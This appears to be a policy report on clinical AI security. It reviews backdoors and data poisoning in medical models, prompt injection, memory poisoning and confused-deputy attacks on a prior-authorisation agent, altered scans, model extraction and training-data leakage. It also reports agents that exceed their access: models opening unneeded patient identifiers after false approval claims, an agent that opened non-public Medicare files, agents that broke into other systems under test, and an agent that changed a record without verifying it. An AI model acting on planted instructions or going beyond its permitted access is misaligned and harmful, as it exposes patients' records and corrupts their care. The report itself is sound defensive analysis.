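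| Serious harm could pass the human check | Not shown | Plausible, but untested with clinicians | Plausible, but untested with clinicians |
| Shared weakness | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Control exists | Partly, through filtering and output checks | Partly, since local tests can miss a backdoor | Partly, through second readers and traceability |

None of the three passes all five tests. Backdoors expose a coverage gap, since a hospital could check the signature, review the benchmark scores, test the product on its own patients and still miss a backdoor. But no available scan finds backdoors reliably enough for HSCC to require it, so a warning and more testing are the better response for now.

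Poisoning without a trigger is easier to deal with. HSCC could state that acceptance tests must use the hospital's own cases and the exact task the product will perform, because general medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models in both Alber's and Yang's experiments. It could also have hospitals ask vendors which base model and add-ons a product contains, where each came from, who labelled the training data, and whether customers' records go into later versions. FDA's required software inventory wouldn't necessarily answer those questions, because it lists components, not the data used to build them.

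Most of the remaining work falls to vendors, who choose the training data and can retrain a model when something goes wrong. HSCC's delayed secure-by-design document is therefore the best place for detailed requirements. HSCC should treat the 250-document result as a reason to stop relying on dataset size for protection, but not as a measured threshold for medical harm.

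## What changes when clinical AI can act on records and orders?

If an AI summary leaves out a patient's blood thinner, the patient is harmed only if a clinician relies on the summary. An AI agent can turn the same error into a wrong order or a message to an insurer before any clinician sees it. An attacker who misdirects an agent can also use its access to open or change records.

In one 2026 experiment, a user's false claim of approval often led three of five models to open patient identifiers that their tasks didn't require. In another, simulated software faults made agents fail 32% to 68% of tests on tasks they could otherwise complete, even though nobody attacked them. In both experiments, separate software that checked the agent's actions worked better than written instructions alone.

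### One request, from goal to record change

American insurers pay for some scans and treatments only if they have approved them beforehand, a process called prior authorisation. One of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's examples is an agent that handles these requests. Suppose the specialist treating the woman with the lung nodule asks such an agent to get approval for a PET scan, which shows how active the nodule's cells are.

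1. *Goal.* The language model receives the specialist's request along with a list of tools that the agent may use.
2. *Plan.* The model writes out the steps: read the CT report, look up the insurer's criteria, find the matching facts in the chart, fill in the form and submit it.
3. *Tool call.* The model can't open the chart itself. It writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the details to use, such as a patient number. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the tool with the agent's login and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses the next step.
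4. *Record change.* After several rounds, the model writes a call that changes something, such as submitting the form or entering the scan as an order. Once the orchestrator runs it, the record system saves the change and other software can act on it.

These calls can use FHIR, a standard for exchanging health information. The major record vendors support it, so *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with health records, runs on a FHIR server.

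In the third step, the model only proposes a tool call, and the orchestrator carries it out. A hospital can therefore put a check between them that blocks forbidden calls, whatever the model's input contains.

### Four ways to misdirect the agent

OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December, separate from its list for language models. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK then wrote joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) released on 1 May. Four of the problems these documents describe apply directly to the prior-authorisation agent.

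One attack on OWASP's list is goal hijacking, which Microsoft summarises as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. For example, instructions hidden in a family doctor's referral might make the agent request the wrong scan. HSCC names faxes, imported records and patient forms as routes for such instructions, and its guide recommends inspecting all inputs to a language model, including those from external sources. A hospital that screens only typed requests would therefore not be following the guide.

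The agent can also misuse a tool it has permission to use. It needs to read charts, so its login gives it access to the chart-reading tool. If planted text makes it read unrelated patients' charts, the login check won't stop it.

A third problem is that one agent can use another's privileges. The prior-authorisation agent may have no right to change medications, but it might be able to send requests to another agent that does. If the medication agent accepts every request from inside the hospital, anyone who can influence the prior-authorisation agent can indirectly change a prescription. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with overly broad access. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to it and uses the agent to approve payments. The audit log looks normal because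 a trusted agent carried out every action.

An attacker can plant a false note in the agent's stored memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a health-record agent whose memory all staff share. The attacker gets the agent to store a short, plausible note that swaps one patient's identity for another's. A doctor who later asks about the first patient receives the second patient's history and may prescribe based on it. Unlike text hidden in a letter, which affects whoever uses that letter, a false memory can mislead staff who have never seen the attacker's message.

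It isn't clear how much access an attacker needs for a memory attack. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) mapped the routes an attacker could take through a model of a healthcare assistant, and assumed that the attacker must compromise the orchestration before poisoning shared memory. But in the health-record attack, the agent writes the false note itself, so an ordinary user account might be enough.

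Nagaraja and Bahsi also found that many attack routes pass through a few shared points. This finding supports putting defences at the orchestrator and its connections to tools, where one check can block several kinds of attack. Their scores for how easily an attacker could complete each route are estimates, not results from attacks on a working system.

### Why reviewing the agent's work comes too late

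A clinician who finds an error in an AI scribe's draft can correct it before she signs. If an agent has already acted, her review can only limit the damage. She may be able to withdraw a request to an insurer, but she can't take back a record that the agent sent to the wrong person. A nurse may already have carried out a wrong medication order.

HSCC places an automated prior-authorisation agent at Level 3 or higher on its five-level scale of autonomy, even if someone reviews its decisions later, because the agent has already acted by then. HSCC also warns that a Level 2 system with tools may be more dangerous than a Level 3 system without them.

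*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent behaviour, includes an example of a warning that arrives too late. A user tells an agent to mark a patient's COVID-19 status as positive, citing confirmed laboratory results. The agent makes the change immediately. The record system then reports that the update succeeded, but also that nobody has verified the result and that another laboratory record is negative. The agent should have checked for conflicting results before changing the record.

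A later review can also miss the problem. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) warns that a plausible answer may depend on an order that the agent never carried out or an action that nobody authorised. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out a similar gap in an earlier benchmark. MedAgentBench originally checked whether an agent had written a valid request to change a record but never ran the request, so a high score didn't show that the correct order had reached the chart.

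### False claims of approval

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested whether agents open patient identifiers when a task doesn't require them. The team, which is separate from the Lee groups that attacked medical chatbots, gave five models nine clinical tasks and 100 synthetic patient records. Some tasks required the patient's identity, while others needed only clinical facts.

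Each set of identifiers contained a canary, a distinctive marker that the researchers could search for. They counted it as silent access when an agent opened the identifiers but the canary didn't appear in its answer. They ran 374,000 trials across four levels of written policy and seven ways of phrasing the request.

| Model | Opened unneeded identifiers, weakest policy | Opened unneeded identifiers, strictest policy |
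|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.8% to 96.9% | 1.3% to 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The user's wording greatly affected how often the models opened identifiers. Under the three stricter policies, the models in the first row opened them in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user simply requested the clinical work, and in 43% to 76% when the user claimed without evidence that the workflow had approval. Opening the identifiers didn't clearly make the answers more complete.

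Someone who read only the answers would have missed much of this access. Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of the three models' unnecessary uses of the identifier tool left no canary in the answer.

The experiment doesn't show that patients would be harmed. HIPAA limits use of patient information to the minimum necessary but exempts treatment, so Lee and colleagues propose their stricter standard as one a hospital could choose, not as a legal test. They tested neither instructions planted in documents nor tools that place orders. A false claim of approval could be much more dangerous if it also worked on an ordering tool.

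The researchers then tested a check that allows or blocks each tool call a model proposes before it runs, using 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. When DeepSeek checked its own proposals, it allowed 0.9% of the unnecessary calls and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed none of the unnecessary calls and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but only because it used the researchers' labels for which tasks needed identifiers.

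These are best-case results, because the two models also received the criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks. A hospital would have to write its own criterion for each kind of work and check that safeguards didn't block necessary work. Under the second-strictest policy, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make 15.4% of the identifier requests its tasks required.

### Attacks on simulated clinical agents

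*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents against injected instructions in simulated settings, including a medical one. For most models, attacks in the user's request succeeded more often than attacks planted in the agent's surroundings. Planted attacks may still matter more to a hospital, because an outsider can send a letter but usually can't log in as the specialist. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 made the agent much better at ordinary clinical work but no more secure, so a hospital shouldn't assume a model upgrade will prevent these attacks.

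*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes an attack set built for one medical application, with 20 scenarios for each of three routes. In one route, a logged-in user alters data on its way from the browser to the server. A redesigned version closes this route by never using those data to build the model's instructions. The other two routes are documents the system looks up and free-text fields in the patient's record. Across their 40 scenarios, the attacker tries to change a diagnosis in 16 and extract data in 14, but tries to make the agent misuse a tool in only five. Even an attack set designed for a medical agent may therefore reveal little about harmful actions.

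None of these experiments attacked an agent in use at a hospital. Mindgard's test of Doctronic came closer, but it covered only the public chatbot.

### What agents have done without an attacker

An agent can damage a record when other software fails. For example, it might order a scan and receive a timeout message. The record system may have saved the order before the connection failed, or it may have saved nothing. The patient ends up with two orders if the agent tries again after the first was saved, and with none if it gives up when nothing was saved.

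Zhan and colleagues simulated this and other faults, including outdated results and data from the wrong patient. They tested nine configurations of small open models on 255 tasks in a virtual record system, with 806 fault tests for each configuration. To complete a task safely, an agent had to answer correctly, make every required change and make no forbidden one. Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, safely completed 87.8% of the fault-free tasks but only 44.8% of the fault tests.

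In 60 tests, the record system saved an order but the agent received a timeout. Qwen3-8B created five duplicate orders when it chose how to respond, and 51 under a standard rule to retry after an error. Retrying works well when a program only reads information, but it is dangerous when the program places an order.

Zhan and colleagues also built MedGuard, software that sits between the agent and its tools. It checks that results belong to the right patient, and after a timeout it compares the record with its earlier state to see whether the order went through. For three of the four models in a follow-up, MedGuard worked much better than giving the agent written recovery instructions:

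| Model | Safe completion with faults, no help | With written instructions | With MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 92.2% |

MedGuard showed no clear benefit for the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the main experiment, it also increased the number of tests in which Llama left the record in an unsafe state, from 125 to 174 of the 202 fault tests that required an action. For Gemma-3-12B, the number fell from 67 to 5. A hospital would therefore have to test a safeguard like this with the model it planned to use.

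MedGuard also depends on an up-to-date record. When a saved order took time to appear, all four models failed all 60 tests. The experiment doesn't show how often such faults happen in hospitals, and larger models may handle them better.

Agents have also exceeded their limits outside simulations. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of this until 10 September, 12 weeks later. The incident is weak evidence of how a hospital's own agent would behave, because this was a general agent rather than a clinical product. But it shows that an agent can affect a health body that neither bought nor runs it. HSCC's agent rules apply to organisations that run agents, so the owner of a portal has to rely on ordinary access controls and monitoring.

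OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents under test broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in an August notice about an agent incident that an agent may achieve its objective through a shortcut the user never intended. It recommended that people approve and monitor what agents do. The government learned of the Medicare access a month later.

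### Would HSCC's requirements stop these failures?

The Health Sector Coordinating Council sets out six principles for agents. The ones most relevant here require least privilege, human approval, logging and a way to halt the agent.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools, data and actions that its purpose requires. For example, HSCC says an agent that drafts notes should have no login that lets it submit orders. This would limit the damage if an attacker hijacked the agent's goal. HSCC also says that one agent must not gain extra access by calling another. It recommends that agents keep no memory between sessions, which would stop the patient-swapping attack, although the hospital would lose the convenience of shared memory.

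The requirement is too vague to prevent the unnecessary access that Lee and colleagues found. A prior-authorisation agent needs the patient's name and insurance number to fill in the form, but not to check whether her nodule meets the insurer's criteria. Because the agent's purpose includes both tasks, a hospital could give it constant access to the identifier tool and still claim to have followed the principle. HSCC recommends short-lived logins where feasible, but it doesn't require a new access decision for each step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give clearer advice to verify an agent's authorisation for each request, because permission granted at start-up may no longer be appropriate.

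HSCC's list of actions that need human approval includes changing a medical record, submitting an order, contacting a patient and anything hard to reverse. If the hospital's software enforced this, a clinician could stop a wrong order before it reached the record. But HSCC relaxes the requirement for systems below its Critical tier. High-risk systems need human approval for "categories of consequential actions". A hospital might take this to mean that a clinician must approve every order, or that a manager can approve ordering as a category once, after which the agent could place orders alone. Medium-risk systems may carry out routine actions approved in advance.

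Logging would expose access that doesn't show in the AI's answer, though it wouldn't stop a harmful action. HSCC wants each log entry to show what data the agent used and which person authorised its operation. Someone still has to read the logs, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be too long and repetitive to interpret easily. They also recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs, so that a compromised agent can't hide its actions.

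HSCC also requires a way to interrupt an agent mid-task, tested at least once a year. This helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and it can leave work half done. If staff halt an agent after it has cancelled one blood thinner but before it has ordered the replacement, the patient may get neither. HSCC says the process must avoid harming patients, so hospitals would need to include half-finished orders in their tests. After a timeout, staff would also have to check whether the last order went through.

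### Approval fatigue

Human approval can fail when people have too much to approve. Suppose a clinic sends 40 prior-authorisation requests a day and each involves five actions that need approval. Staff would make 200 decisions a day, which would take an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. Most of the actions would be correct, so a tired clinician could easily start approving them without reading them.

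OWASP (2025) lists cases in which an agent's confident, polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions. None of HSCC's six principles specifies what an approver should see or how many approvals one person can handle, so a hospital could satisfy the approval requirement with a button under the agent's own summary.

A better approval screen would show the patient's name, the exact change and the source document, all taken directly from the record system. Hospitals could also require approval only for actions that could do serious or lasting harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could classify its own harmful action as routine.

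These ideas are reasonable but untested in these studies. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues had clinicians use an approval screen, so their results don't show how many bad actions a busy clinician would catch.

### The five tests

| Test | Planted text makes an agent act | False claim of approval opens identifiers | Software fault leads to a wrong record change |
|---|---|---|---|
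| Works on current systems | Shown on simulated agents, but not on hospital products | Shown on 2026 models, but not on hospital products | Shown on small open models, but not on hospital products |
| Realistic access | Yes, if the agent reads outside documents | Yes, for anyone who can use the agent | No attacker needed, since timeouts happen in ordinary work |
| Serious harm could pass the human check | Yes, if the agent acts first or the approver is careless | Not shown | Yes, if the agent acts first |
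| Shared weakness | Yes | Partly, since two of the five models largely resisted | Yes, among the models tested |
| Control exists | Partly, through limited tools and human approval | Yes, through a check on each call | Partly, through checks like MedGuard's |

None of the three patterns passes every test, mainly because nobody has reproduced them on a hospital product. The evidence doesn't yet justify a new set of agent requirements, but HSCC could clarify the existing ones by stating that permissions apply to each task, defining approval by category, and specifying what an approver must see. It could also add OWASP's agentic list and the joint guidance to its reference list. Both are missing, perhaps because the joint guidance came out in May 2026, the month on the cover of HSCC's guide.

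HSCC also needs to address a conflict with the joint guidance. CISA and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while HSCC sets out controls even for agents that directly affect patients. A prior-authorisation agent handles sensitive records, so a hospital that followed the joint guidance literally wouldn't use one. For now, a hospital could let the agent look up the criteria and fill in the form, but give it no login that can submit the form or change the record. The specialist would submit the request herself.

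## Do altered scans, copied models and leaked training data call for new rules?

Image classifiers have no tools to misuse, so limits on an agent's tools don't protect them. The older threats to these models are evasion, model extraction and training-data leakage. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide already names all three, so new evidence matters only if it shows that the advice is too vague or would fail. Recent experiments support a few requirements more precise than the guide's, mainly on how to test models and check that nobody has altered a scan.

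### Two ways to alter a scan

Someone who wanted the hospital's classifier to miss the woman's lung nodule could add a small change, $\delta$, to the original CT image, $x$:

$$x' = x + \delta,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le c$$

The second part means that no pixel changes by more than $c$. If $c$ is small enough, a radiologist sees the same nodule in $x'$ as in $x$. The classifier may still label the nodule harmless, because many tiny changes can add up when they all move its score in the same direction. In the simplest method, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error. That calculation requires the model's parameters or a good imitation of the model.

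Removing the nodule from the image is a different attack, because the change can be large and is meant to deceive the radiologist as well as the software. A more robust classifier would help against small changes, but it could not find a nodule that is no longer in the image.

Researchers demonstrated both attacks in 2019. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues warned about evasion. Eniolade (2026) recounts in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* that they showed that an attacker who partly understood a model could mislead it with changes a clinician wouldn't notice, and that insurance fraud was a plausible motive. Mirsky and colleagues used a generative model to add and remove signs of lung cancer in CT scans, and the altered scans misled both radiologists and a detection program. In an authorised test, they also intercepted and altered scans on a working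 hospital's network.

### Recent results on chest X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pixel limit with an image generator. The generator rebuilds the X-ray, and the attack adjusts the generator's text input until the classifier fails. Because the generator has learned what images look like, the result can stay realistic even though the changes go beyond faint noise.

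They measured the damage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased scan above a random healthy one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The single-disease task was to detect atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung.

| Task and classifier | Unaltered scans | FGSM | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
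| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

A tester who tried only FGSM would have concluded that two of the three atelectasis classifiers were fairly robust. But the generator attack reduced one of those two to near-chance performance and the other to below chance.

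A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. The interpretation changed for about a quarter of the multi-disease images, so the attack may have altered the visible disease as well as fooling the classifier. The study appears to have used one clinician, and Pal and colleagues say that several radiologists should repeat the assessment. They also didn't test whether a radiologist who saw the classifier's wrong answer would accept it.

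A radiologist who reads every scan independently would probably still find most of the disease. The danger is greater when software decides which scans she reads first, or clears apparently normal scans without her review.

The attacker in this experiment needed access to the classifier's internals, and would also have to alter the image before it reached the hospital's AI. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tested a different attack on 100 chest X-rays, lists compromised scanners, storage systems and networks as places where an attacker could alter images. As with surgical video, someone with that access could simply replace the image.

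Radiologists can't be relied on to spot fabricated images either. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a 2025 study by Tordjman and colleagues, in which 17 experienced radiologists looked at synthetic chest X-rays. The detection rate was 41% without prompting and 75% once they knew some images were synthetic. The images were entirely synthetic, so the rates could differ for real scans with a single nodule added or removed. Tools for making synthetic images are also becoming easier to get. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made disease-specific X-rays with two general-purpose image models.

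### Checking scans as well as models

Technical defences recovered little of the lost accuracy. The generator attack cut the multi-disease EfficientNet model's AUROC from 0.80 on unaltered scans to 0.44. Blurring the image raised it to 0.46, as did JPEG compression. Adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with correct labels to the training data, raised it to 0.54 at best.

HSCC recommends testing "adversarial robustness" before launch, after major updates and at least once a year, but only for systems in its High and Critical tiers. A classifier that a radiologist supervises would therefore usually be exempt. For small pixel changes, that exemption is reasonable if the radiologist reads the scan herself, but it would be a mistake if she only glanced at scans the software had marked as normal.

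For systems that do need the test, the guide doesn't specify which attacks to try. A vendor could run only FGSM, pass, and truthfully report that it had tested robustness. HSCC could prevent this by asking vendors to name the attacks they used and to include at least one that is tailored to the model and keeps the scan realistic.

Testing may also be getting cheaper. Eniolade gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four checks, including an evasion test. GPT-4.1 completed all 18 runs correctly for a total of $8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same for $12. GPT-4o completed only 11. The tested models were small and used tables of patient data, so this doesn't show that an agent could audit a commercial CT product. Hospitals also usually don't have the vendor's model file.

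Robustness tests can't address an attacker removing a nodule from a scan. HSCC requires hashes and digital signatures for models, and encryption for all AI data. Encryption stops an outsider from altering a scan in transit, but an intruder with write access to the image archive can change it after it has been decrypted. A signature added by the scanner when it creates the image would reveal that change, as well as small pixel changes made by any method.

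Scan signing has practical problems. A compromised scanner could sign a false image, older machines may not support signing, and legitimate processing such as compression changes the file. Hospitals would also need a way to handle unsigned discs from outside centres without delaying care. HSCC should extend its integrity wording to cover clinical images now, but wait for a hospital trial before requiring signatures.

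### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker trains an imitation of a model on that model's answers instead of labels from doctors. This works even if the vendor keeps the model's parameters and training data secret.

Raj, Swaika and colleagues copied a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer on ultrasound in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025). They sent the classifier 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and received its top answer for each, without a probability. Their best copy was 77% accurate, compared with 90% for the original. In an earlier comparison, two radiologists scored 70% and 68%, so even an imperfect copy could be commercially valuable.

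Copying a clinical model doesn't always require images from its field of medicine. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) copied CheXagent, which writes chest X-ray reports, using 1,500 queries based on everyday photographs. On one set of real X-rays, a copy built from a general model reached 75% of CheXagent's score for clinical content. Another copy reached 90%, but it started from a version of CheXagent with only the clinical training of its language component removed. An outsider might not have access to such a version.

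The main danger to patients is that an attacker can use a copied model to refine an altered scan out of the vendor's sight, and send the scan to the original model only when it seems to work. The copy gives the attacker parameters to inspect, which is the access that Pal and colleagues needed. The attack succeeds if the two models make similar mistakes.

Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They used their unfinished copy to calculate changes to the photographs that would draw more varied reports from CheXagent. After one such change to a picture of a mushroom, CheXagent reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. This is far from a working attack on a patient's scan, because the picture was clearly not an X-ray. None of these extraction studies used a copy to hide a disease from the original model.

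A copied chatbot can also be less safe than the original. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, spent about $12 training a copy of the medical language model Meditron-7B on its answers to harmless questions. The copy gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the copy's base model before training. Meditron's own safeguards were therefore weak too. A vendor couldn't correct a copy that someone else was running.

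HSCC tells organisations to limit query rates, look for unusual patterns, ask vendors about their defences and protect the model in contracts. A check for unsuitable images would probably catch photographs sent to an X-ray model, but not Raj and colleagues' ultrasound frames. Their 5,000 queries, spread over 30 days, would come to 167 a day, which could look like normal customer use. Hiding the model's probabilities wouldn't have stopped them either, and none of the three defences they tested worked consistently. Those defences deliberately distort the model's answers, and when they hindered the copy, they usually made the original less accurate too, which would not be a worthwhile trade-off in a cancer test.

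Copying a model mainly harms its vendor, and no available control reliably prevents it, so HSCC has little reason to add requirements for hospitals. Vendors should follow HSCC's existing advice by verifying customers' identities and reviewing their queries over months as well as minutes.

HSCC could easily correct the MITRE ATLAS references in its guide's threat-model template. The template lists AML.T0044 for model extraction, while Kiribuchi and colleagues match the attack to AML.T0024.002. It also leaves the reference for prompt injection blank, although ATLAS has an entry for it. A security team that relied on the template could look up the wrong technique or none.

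### What a model can reveal about its patients

Training-data leakage covers three questions that need separate tests:

- *Membership inference* asks whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The attacker usually needs the record, or much of it, to ask. The answer can still be sensitive, for example if every patient in the data attended an HIV clinic.
- *Reconstruction*, which includes model inversion, recovers features of the training data, such as a patient's test result or an approximate image.
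- *Verbatim memorisation* occurs when a language model stores passages from its training text. An attacker who can get it to repeat them may obtain names or clinical notes without having had any part of the record.

Membership inference is possible because models often answer more confidently about records they trained on. An attacker can learn what that difference looks like by training "shadow" models on records the attacker has chosen. The risk is higher when a model fits its training data too closely, which Eniolade notes is common with small hospital datasets. He also cites research suggesting that the standard shadow-model test underestimates leakage, so a good result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

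In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek and Yun (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell which records had been used to train Llemr, a model that answers questions about health records. They tried standard attacks based on how well the model predicts a record's text, and one that used paraphrases. Their preliminary finding was "limited but measurable membership leakage". They tested only for membership, so the result doesn't show whether Llemr would repeat a patient's note or reveal an identifier.

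HSCC has fairly detailed advice on memorisation. It tells organisations that fine-tune language models on clinical data to assess the risk, remove duplicate records and plant canaries, which reveal memorisation if the model later repeats them. Its red-team tests include data extraction and model inversion but not membership inference, although HSCC recommends testing for that before an organisation shares synthetic data. The omission is hard to justify, since a model trained on real records could also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data.

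HSCC also lists differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient can affect the trained model. In its basic form, the guarantee is:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

$D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one patient's records, $M$ is the training process, and $S$ is any set of models it might produce. A small $\varepsilon$ means the training result would be almost as likely without that patient's records. At $\varepsilon = 1$, those records can change the probability by a factor of at most 2.7. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is about 22,000, which guarantees very little, though the model may leak much less in practice.

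Developers usually achieve this by capping each patient's influence during training and adding random noise. Both can make the model less accurate, and how much depends on $\varepsilon$, the amount of data and the task. Accuracy is likely to fall most for rare diseases, because the model has few cases from which to learn the pattern despite the noise. A model could keep nearly all of its average accuracy and still become worse at finding an uncommon cancer.

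HSCC's advice on fine-tuning includes differential privacy but gives no value for $\varepsilon$ or acceptable loss of accuracy, so two vendors could both claim to use it while offering very different protection. A universal limit would be premature because there has been so little testing on clinical products. HSCC could instead have vendors disclose $\varepsilon$ and report accuracy with and without the privacy protection, including for rare conditions. It should also add membership inference to its red-team list for models trained on patient records. Preventing leaks matters because, as HSCC acknowledges, it may be impossible to remove one patient's influence from a trained model.

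## Which dangerous failures need no attacker?

Clinical AI can endanger patients even when nobody attacks it. A breast-screening AI tested in London would have recalled two to three times as many women as human readers did, because its settings came from older scans. At a Californian medical centre, about one AI-drafted note in 20 contained an error that could have caused serious harm if the doctor had left it in. A vendor's update can also change which patients a model flags, and several products can repeat the same mistake. Hospitals rely on staff to catch these errors, but staff can miss them or lose practice at working without the tool.

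### Drift in breast screening

Google's mammography AI gives each scan a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as a recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test at 12 London sites in which the AI's results didn't affect anyone's care. The team had set the thresholds using scans from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team reset the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

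Only the threshold no longer suited the new scans. The AI still ranked them as well as the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both. *Validation is not enough* describes two other clinical systems whose AUROC stayed near its original level while their estimates of patients' risk became wrong. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model built on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 on visits from the next six years. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting beds grew from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed all of these problems.

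New equipment may explain part of the shift in breast screening. In a larger study of past scans, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one. The conditions for this kind of drift are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing settings and software versions differed between 498 UK systems and changed over time, but it didn't measure the effect on AI. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of flagged scans by nearly a third. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, some breast ultrasound models worked well with new scanner software and others did not.

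It is harder to say how often drift does harm. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but warns that that figure doesn't predict what share of pathology tools will do so.

Extra recalls show up within weeks, but missed cancers can take years to appear. Kelly and colleagues' silent test included only 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women, too few to quickly reveal a small loss of sensitivity. If the threshold had drifted the other way, the AI would have recalled too few women, and the problem could have lasted much longer.

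### What AI scribes add and leave out

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in mid-2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5% and, in 9.3%, real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. The physicians didn't check the drafts against recordings, so they may have missed some errors.

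Other studies report lower rates partly because they count sentences instead of notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If 1.47% of sentences contained an invention and the inventions were randomly distributed, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. *Beyond human ears* reports that some studies count only factual errors as hallucinations, while others also count omissions.

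Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which 20 AI scribes, all approved for purchase by the province, each processed two simulated consultations. All 20 made at least one error, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. Nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed details about mental health, according to the blog post *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (Crooks and Liars, 2026). Although the minister responsible for procurement replied that the errors came from tests, not real appointments, about 5,000 Ontario doctors use scribes.

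*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found such errors in patients' records. Twenty-seven scribes are in use in England, and none has to meet the rules for medical devices. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a patient whose MRI summary said "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves. The AI recorded demyelination, which is linked to multiple sclerosis. These reports don't give an error rate, but they suggest that clinicians don't catch every serious mistake.

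### When an update changes the answers

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the mammography product Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk.

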